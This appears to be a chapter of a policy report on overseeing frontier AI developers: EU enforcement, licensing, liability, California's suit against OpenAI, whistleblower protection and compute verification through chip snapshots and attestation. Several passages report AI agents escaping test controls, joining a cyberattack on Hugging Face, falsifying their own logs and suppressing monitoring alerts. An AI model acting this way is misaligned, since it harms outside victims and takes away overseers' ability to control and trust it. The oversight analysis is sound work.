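By late November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) records no evaluation, withdrawal or fine in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Three months is not long for a new regulator, so this slow progress doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to act. In an open letter described in the newsletter, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to use its full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, since its strictest rules depend on the companies' own declarations. Without that capacity, the Commission might have to base an evaluation on evidence that the developer had selected.

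The EU can also use the Digital Services Act against OpenAI. In August the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Act in July. But the Act concerns matters such as illegal content and the protection of minors on services that people in Europe use, so it would be an awkward way to deal with an unreleased model.

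### Licences

Under all these laws, a developer may go ahead unless somebody intervenes. A licensing law instead requires the developer to get approval first. The FDA regulates new medicines this way, requiring approval at more than one point.

Before a company tests an experimental drug on people, it must send the FDA its trial plan and the results of earlier laboratory work. It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial by imposing a "clinical hold". The FDA can also impose a hold later if the trial becomes too dangerous. After the trials, the company must apply for approval to sell the drug and supply substantial evidence that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Officials examine the data, can inspect factories and trial sites, and aim to decide on a standard application in about ten months. They can withdraw approval later.

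A licensing system for AI could require a developer to apply before a large training run, again before its staff use the model for ordinary work, and again before selling it. The first application might describe the planned tests, the security of the weights and the results that would stop the run. A promise to deliver test results by a set date, for example, would become a condition of the licence, and a regulator could impose a hold if the company missed that date.

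A licence requirement solves the jurisdiction problem described earlier for developers that apply, because they must tell the regulator about a training run before starting it. It also gives them a reason to produce evidence quickly, since delay costs them money instead of helping them avoid scrutiny. To find developers that train models without applying, officials need independent evidence, such as records from data centres.

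Just Security favours licences for training runs above a set amount of computing power, and authority to pause deployment when a model crosses a defined line. It argues that this authority to pause would preserve innovation because the regulator would intervene only when a developer wanted to release a model widely. But a regulator that waited until then could not have intervened over the research model in the Hugging Face attack. A licensing requirement would have covered that model if its training run was above the threshold, but would also interfere much more with research.

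A licence needs a standard for the applicant to meet. In a drug trial, researchers can compare patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not. AI developers have no equally reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability or won't try to deceive its users. Just Security makes a similar complaint about the EU Act, which requires developers to reduce risks without specifying by how much. Vague standards do even more damage under licensing, because officials who must approve or refuse every application may approve weak arguments, or refuse good ones for fear of being blamed for an accident.

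Delaying a product can also harm people. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, and he thought they had left patients worse off. Other researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. Peltzman also made a broader point that applies to AI. People harmed by a bad approval are easy to identify, but those whom a delayed product would have helped usually never learn of it.

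Licensing can also protect established companies. When Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to hinder smaller rivals. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug that includes clinical data. A fee of that size would matter little to a company that could afford a frontier training run, and a high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups. Licensing would instead hurt companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would have to pay for idle staff and chips during the months they waited for a decision. Officials would also learn much of what they know from companies they had already licensed, and might come to regard those companies' methods as the only safe ones.

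These objections are strongest against requiring a licence for every new model, and weaker against requiring one only for a few very large training runs, with a narrow condition such as adequate protection of the weights. Inspectors can check that protection without knowing how to measure a model's intentions.

### Making developers pay for harm

Instead of approving conduct in advance, the law can let people sue after something goes wrong. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take precautions, and the government doesn't have to decide which ones. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell set out when this works better than regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four conditions:

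- Liability has the advantage if the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and how to reduce them.
- Regulation has the advantage if the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
- Regulation also has the advantage if the company might escape a lawsuit, for example because victims can't prove who harmed them.
- Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only when there is a dispute, while regulators must check companies that never cause harm.

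Because outsiders cannot inspect AI models, developers know much more about them than officials do, which is an argument for making developers liable and letting them choose the precautions. But the same opacity makes it harder for victims to sue. Even Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward, and a smaller victim with less skill might never have found the break-in.

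If a developer is liable only for negligence, the court must decide what a careful company would have done, and developers have most of the evidence and expertise. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so the victim needs to prove only what happened and who caused it.

The two conditions that favour regulation are easy to express in a formula. Suppose that a precaution costs x and lowers the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁. The accident would cause harm H, the company has assets A, and there is a probability s that victims sue successfully. A company that considers only its own expected costs takes the precaution if:

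x < s(p₀ − p₁) × min(H, A)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets, because a court cannot collect more than the developer has. Suppose a $500 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it would save society $1 billion on average. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion, the precaution would save it at most $200 million on average. Even a developer rich enough to pay in full would refuse the precaution if victims had only a 40% chance of winning, because taking it would save the developer only $400 million on average.

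Liability is even less effective at preventing catastrophes. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, liability gives it no extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger. Liability therefore works best for harms that can be traced to a company and that cost less than its assets, and many cyberattacks may meet both conditions. Shavell thought society could combine liability with regulation. Regulation can set a minimum level of care, and the threat of a lawsuit can encourage companies to take further precautions that officials don't know about.

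### Insurance and punitive damages

A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims would have someone to sue even if the company went bankrupt. Because insurers must pay for accidents, they would also have reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each nuclear plant to carry its own insurance and all operators to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion. The Act also limits the industry's liability, so the public still bears part of the largest risks.

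Insurers would find it hard to price insurance against an AI catastrophe because they have no history of such losses. Like any other overseer, they would depend on the developer for information, although they could refuse cover if they didn't get it. An insurer would care only about losses up to the policy's limit, so it might inspect carefully for the risk of data breaches but do little to check for catastrophes that would exceed the limit many times over.

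The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to deal with uninsurable risks. A developer would pay extra after a small accident if the same conduct might have caused a disaster too large for it to pay for. If a certain kind of carelessness causes a $1 trillion catastrophe once for every 1,000 minor incidents, each minor incident would carry an additional penalty of $1 billion.

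The proposal fits an event like the Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage but showed that agents could escape and cooperate. But the ratio in the calculation would be little more than a guess. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Legislators would probably have to change the law, but the Supreme Court's limit rests on the Constitution, which ordinary legislation cannot override. A developer facing such penalties would also have more reason to conceal minor incidents.

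### California's suit against OpenAI

California used existing laws to sue over the cyberattacks, without waiting for a new liability law. Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It was the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The two claims rest on broad, long-standing laws, one banning unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other covering public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

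The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but removed their safeguards while training and testing them. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint also mentions attacks on code databases, websites and foreign government systems, and one in which agents gained administrator access to critical parts of OpenAI's own network.

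OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some incidents may have been trivial, but the total could also be too low if OpenAI missed some or defined losing control narrowly.

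OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Similar incidents at other companies may help OpenAI argue that it met industry standards, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that it misled people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

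### How much $2,500 per violation could be

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation in a separate suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

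The total depends on what the court counts as one violation, which is still undecided. The table shows some possibilities, assuming the state proves every violation against both named defendants. The number of people in the last row is invented.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
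| Each message or file the agents exchanged | 70,000 | $350 million |
| Each person who relied on a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first total is about the value of the free computing that the Hugging Face investigators used, and would be insignificant to a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have accepted very large counts of violations in cases about misleading statements, so counting messages is less far-fetched than it seems. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Bonta therefore has a financial reason to stress what OpenAI told the public, as well as what its agents did.

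A court order could matter more than the money. California's frontier AI law gives officials no power to halt a model, but a judge can order a business to stop an unlawful practice or remove a public nuisance. Such an order might prohibit OpenAI from testing any model without certain safeguards, even one it never intends to sell. The judge would have to decide which safeguards were adequate, probably after hearing conflicting expert testimony, and someone would then have to check that OpenAI was complying.

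### How a lawsuit forces disclosure

Before suing, Bonta's office served OpenAI in September with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that the company still hadn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. An official can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and the company can argue that the demand is too broad.

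A lawsuit provides a second way to get information, called discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. California's lawyers can request documents, send written questions that OpenAI must answer under oath, and question employees and managers in person. If OpenAI refuses, they can ask the judge to order it to comply. If it disobeys the order, the judge can fine it, and in serious cases can treat disputed facts as proven or decide the case against it.

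Discovery can reveal a developer's reasons as well as its conduct. The assessors at OpenAI cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, but a court can order the company to produce the relevant ones. Messages written before the attack might show whether staff had warned that the test environment was insecure, and how their managers replied. American lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made public millions of pages of internal documents, including evidence that the companies had long known about the dangers they publicly denied.

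The public may still see little of this evidence. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential during discovery, and communications with lawyers are normally privileged. If the parties settle before trial, the settlement could require OpenAI to publish documents, as some of the tobacco settlements did, or it could leave most of them sealed. Discovery is also slow, so it is better for establishing what a company has done than for stopping a training run already under way.

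The suit may also make developers less candid. In it, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Without these disclosures, outsiders would know less and the state might have a weaker case, so a developer's lawyers could advise against publishing such findings. A legal duty to report them would reduce this problem because developers could then be penalized for keeping quiet. Legislators could also bar prosecutors from basing a fine solely on a prompt, voluntary report, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself.

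### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The agency can demand documents and sworn answers without first filing a lawsuit, so it could compare how several developers handled the same kind of incident. It generally keeps such material confidential while it investigates.

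The FTC has no special authority over frontier AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that publishes a safety promise and secretly breaks it may be deceiving its customers. If a developer made the sample promise publicly and then continued the run, the FTC could treat the voluntary commitment as almost binding. It would have to show that the promise was clear and mattered to consumers, which gives companies another reason to word their commitments vaguely.

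The agency usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception, though it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. It has sometimes made companies delete models instead. In 2021 it accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with their photos. A similar order would take away much of what a frontier developer gained from a forbidden training run, which the capped fines in the state laws cannot do.

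## Employees who report what overseers cannot see

California's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal messages, but they have to know which ones to ask for, and an employee who has read the messages can tell them.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and acts when they do. Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, because a patrol spends much of its time on conduct that nobody minds and misses violations outside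 its sample, whereas people who complain do much of the searching themselves.

Overseers can look for problems at AI developers through audits and inspections. Getting others to report problems is harder to arrange, because someone has to notice them first, and outsiders may notice nothing until an internal model has already done damage. Before that, the people best placed to report a problem are mostly employees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar argument for an early draft of SB 53, saying that experts who warn of danger need stronger protection because the models are opaque and there is little regulation.

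### What employees know

Employees may know how a company chose a test, how much time it allowed and who objected. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a *New York Times* report, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The workers said the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

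No test of a model could have revealed that exchange. Representative Greg Casar of Texas had already questioned OpenAI, but the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The emails could matter in court, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI was careless will want to know what its managers had been told.

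Employees can also explain why a company changed a rule. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement eight days before activating it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have failed to meet the original requirement, but an employee who attended the meetings about the change might know.

### Following one report

Suppose a developer has announced a halt under the sample promise. An engineer then notices that a job using a saved copy of the weights is still running under another project's name. She has seen the job's name, the number of chips it uses and an evasive message from her manager. She doesn't know whether the job continues the halted run or the board approved an exception.

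An employee could start by reporting inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously and to give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, must receive summaries at least every quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The board may therefore learn something that managers would have kept from it, but the company still investigates itself.

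If she goes to California's attorney general instead, her protection depends partly on her job. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who only keeps the chips running. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a developer that violates SB 53 breaks California law, and that the state protects any employee who reports this. If the sample promise was part of the company's published framework, she could argue that continuing the run violated SB 53. Otherwise she would need to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe the run posed a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines.

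The attorney general can't act on the employee's word alone, but can now demand the records of one named job on particular dates. Chip logs could confirm that the job ran, and comparing its saved weights with the halted model's might show whether it was the same run. If the company has deleted the records, the employee's copy of the message may be the best remaining evidence, though she may have broken company rules by keeping it.

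Even with proof, officials can't use SB 53 to stop the run, though they could seek a fine or sue under the broader laws that Bonta is using.

### What the laws protect

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The EU relies on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to cover breaches of its own rules. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

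| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **What they can report** | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
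| **Who can receive it** | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside with power to act | The company or public authorities; the public in some cases, such as imminent danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside with power to act |
| **Internal channel** | Anonymous, with monthly updates | Required at firms with 50 or more workers; feedback within three months | None required |
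| **If the company retaliates** | The employee can sue and recover legal fees | The company must prove that it had another reason | Complaint to the Labor Department, then court; reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 is the narrowest of the three. Amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LawAI says the protections apply only to employees whose contracts come under California law. The EU directive covers more people, but it would probably do little for a researcher in San Francisco, who would have to challenge her dismissal in an American court.

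The federal bill would fill most of these gaps. It had not become law when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends on 3 January 2027. Even under the bill, the requirement "substantial and specific" could exclude a worry that a company is slowly losing the ability to supervise its models.

None of the three clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. The directive might, if the disclosure met its conditions for going public.

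### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. The agreements also barred those who signed from mentioning that the restriction existed. Staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

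In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter called for better whistleblower protection and argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The next month, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley wrote to the company about the complaint, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). He also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a release date, which OpenAI denied.

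### The dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. Wang had helped organise support for slowing AI development.

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of being the source of the leak. They asked three OpenAI researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal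 chats with him to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

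The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says that communicating with METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI told him only that it disliked how he had done it. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and had removed company secrets from it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

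The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the information or shown that it reached anyone who shouldn't have had it. The vanished messages make it harder for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing secret. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board. The similarity between the two disputes is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened in the later one.

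On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. As members of the minority party, they couldn't force OpenAI to reply. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify cutting off METR. That fear was at least partly mistaken, because OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors in November. However, evaluators' contact with staff remains restricted.

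SB 53 might help the researchers if they sued over concerns they had raised with a board member or executives. They would have to show that they had reported a danger the law covers and that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, so a court might finally hear why it fired them.

### Why companies restrict outside contact

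A new model design can be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and one message can reveal it. An employee may misjudge in good faith what is safe to share, and the company can't take the information back. Even Anthropic withholds details of model architecture from METR because it considers the risk of leaks high. Disappearing messages on personal phones also prevent an employer from checking whether its rules work. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is plausible because they limit what a thief could read.

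Secrecy rules do less harm when employees know exactly what the rules allow. In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls clear and good rules "a key early test" of whether the company can undo the chilling effect on its staff. OpenAI could approve a messaging system whose records a third party keeps and opens only in a dispute. The company could then investigate a suspected leak without searching personal phones, and an employee could prove that she had shared nothing secret.

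### How likely is a report?

Suppose k employees know about a breach and each independently reports it with probability r. The chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

If each person who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92% when 50 people know, 30% when seven know and only 10% when two know. In the earlier example, a fine of 3% of turnover deterred a breach only if the overseer detected 77% of breaches and could take away the gain. If inspections detect half of all breaches, employees must expose 54% of the rest, which would require 16 people to know about each one. If a few dismissals frightened staff enough to halve each person's chance of reporting, those 16 people would expose only 33% of the breaches that inspections miss. The true figures are unknown, and employees don't decide independently, because a dismissal can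 frighten all of them at once and each may wait for somebody else to speak.

Small teams also make it harder for employees to report anonymously. OpenAI's mission alignment team, for example, had seven members before the company dissolved it, according to a report relayed by Tech Brew (2026). If only seven people know a fact, managers who receive an anonymous report about it have few people to suspect.

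Many employees also have a financial reason to stay silent, because they own shares in their company and a damaging report can cost them money even if nobody retaliates. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which should eventually make it easier for staff to sell before they report, but selling because of undisclosed bad news could be insider trading. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

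Some reports will be wrong. The engineer in the example might have mistaken an approved safety experiment for the forbidden run, and the company might be unable to correct her publicly without revealing what the experiment was. An agency needs people who can check such a claim before it acts. It also has to read the reports it receives. Patrick Wardle, an outside security analyst, told the *New York Times* that his report of a serious flaw sat in OpenAI's official system until he contacted friends at the company.

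Developers may also have fewer human witnesses in future. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites Amodei's statement that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Today, a manager who wants to continue a halted run probably needs several engineers, any of whom might object or talk. If AI agents could do the work, perhaps only the manager would know. The agents' logs could replace some of the engineers' testimony, but the company holds the logs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own command records.

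## Checking compliance through chips, data centres and cryptographic proofs

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house them, even if managers keep most employees out of the project and AI agents falsify their logs. An overseer might use these physical requirements to check compliance with a limit on training without reading the developer's code or weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) repeats a common argument for monitoring computing power in particular: outsiders can detect and measure it, and its few suppliers can withhold it.

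### What outsiders can see

Chip sales are the best guide to who could train a large model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Governments could record the chips as they leave these factories and keep a register of owners. The register would show how much computing power a company had but not how the company used it, and might miss chips sold before the register began.

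Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and give some idea of its size, but not what its chips are working on. A company could also spread its chips over several smaller sites. Shavit points out that training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for the public good.

Electricity use reveals more, because every operation takes energy, but it is a noisy signal if the data centre is also doing permitted work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work had taken place. Even so, in the worst case the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because it is relative to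 the chip's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic, and chips do some other kinds faster. A real cheat might not reach this upper limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

The meter is a weak check because the energy an operation takes depends on the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved, and only the developer knows both. If the overseer can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 5.9% in the most favourable case. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the work of 5,900 chips.

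### Shavit's scheme

Shavit proposed a way to find out what the chips have been doing. It works roughly like this:

1. Governments track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and enter its serial number in a register.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps only a hash, a short code computed from the copy. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but changing the copy would change the hash.
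3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and full sets of weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer must match each hash to a transcript. A group of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world, then repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights.
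6. If the transcript is genuine, the same computers check whether the run obeyed the rule, for example by adding up its computing power or testing the finished model. The inspectors see only the answer.

Under the sample promise, a developer that secretly continued a halted run would leave snapshots of the later weights on the chips it used. It would then have to reveal the run, fake a transcript or refuse to cooperate. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

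### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share q of the developer's chips do hidden work, and inspectors examine n chips at random. The chance that they find at least one of the chips involved is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

For a 95% chance, n is about 3/q. The same arithmetic gave the limit on a model's failure rate after a series of tests without failures.

| Share of chips doing hidden work | Number of chips, if the developer owns 100,000 | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
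|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 60 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 |

Sixty inspections are enough to detect hidden work on 5% of a developer's chips, whether it owns 10,000 or a million. But a secret run that needs 1,000 chips would use 5% of the chips at a developer that owns 20,000 and only 0.1% at one that owns a million, so detecting it takes the most inspections at the largest developers.

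The table assumes that every chip involved has logged a snapshot. Shavit's formula allows for chips that haven't. If each chip logs f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors come after t days, a 95% chance of detection in one round requires:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−ft)))

With one snapshot every ten days, about 95% of the chips doing hidden work will have logged at least one by an inspection after 30 days, and inspectors need to check 62 chips to detect hidden work on 5% of the fleet. With one snapshot every 100 days, only 26% will have logged one, and inspectors need to check 230 chips. More frequent snapshots therefore reduce the number of chips to inspect, but each snapshot can delay the other chips in the run.

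Snapshots taken before a run reached the legal limit don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs at least twice the size of the limit, although an overseer can compensate by searching for runs half the size of the limit.

He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world with a 90% chance of detecting any run of about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, within a month of its completion. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as NVIDIA's H100, this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world may already have more than ten million such chips, but even 30 million would require only about 700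 inspectors, so staffing is probably not the main obstacle.

### Whether the transcript is genuine

A larger sample doesn't help if inspectors can't recognise a false transcript. A forgery that passes the check for one chip would probably pass for the others too, so 3,000 inspections would be little better than 60.

Shavit's check adapts an earlier method called proof-of-learning, which other researchers have spoofed. Because of small variations in the hardware, repeating the same training never gives exactly the same weights, so the check has to tolerate some differences. A determined cheat might also use more computing power on the forgery than on the forbidden run. Shavit suggests that developers log a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model generates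 much of its training data during training.

Scientists also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging.

### Attestation, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Inspectors must also know that the chips ran the logging software. Hardware attestation is meant to show this. A chip computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. An overseer can compare the hash with that of an approved program, and the signature shows which machine produced the hash. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the overseer doesn't have to trust the other software on the machine. But the overseer must still trust the chipmaker and whoever checks the reports. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent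 evidence* (2026) therefore describes attestation as changing whom the overseer has to trust, without removing the need for trust.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where a program can process data that the machine's owner can't read. A developer could put in its model's weights and an evaluator its secret test questions. Both would inspect the program beforehand, and only the score would come out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

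Cloud companies already sell enclaves, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models lets customers use one to confirm which model produced an answer. Enclaves also have security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies. The risk is greater when the suspected cheat is the developer, because it has the chips in its own building and can physically tamper with them.

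*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that issues signed records of training jobs. An engineer submits the model, data and settings, and the system returns the trained model with a signed list of what went into it. Anyone checking the list can detect later changes. But the records cover only jobs submitted to the system, and a developer is unlikely to submit a job it wants to keep secret.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an overseer check which model produced an answer without trusting the chip that ran it. The developer first publishes a hash of its weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. When the overseer sends a question, the developer returns the model's answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The overseer learns nothing else about the weights.

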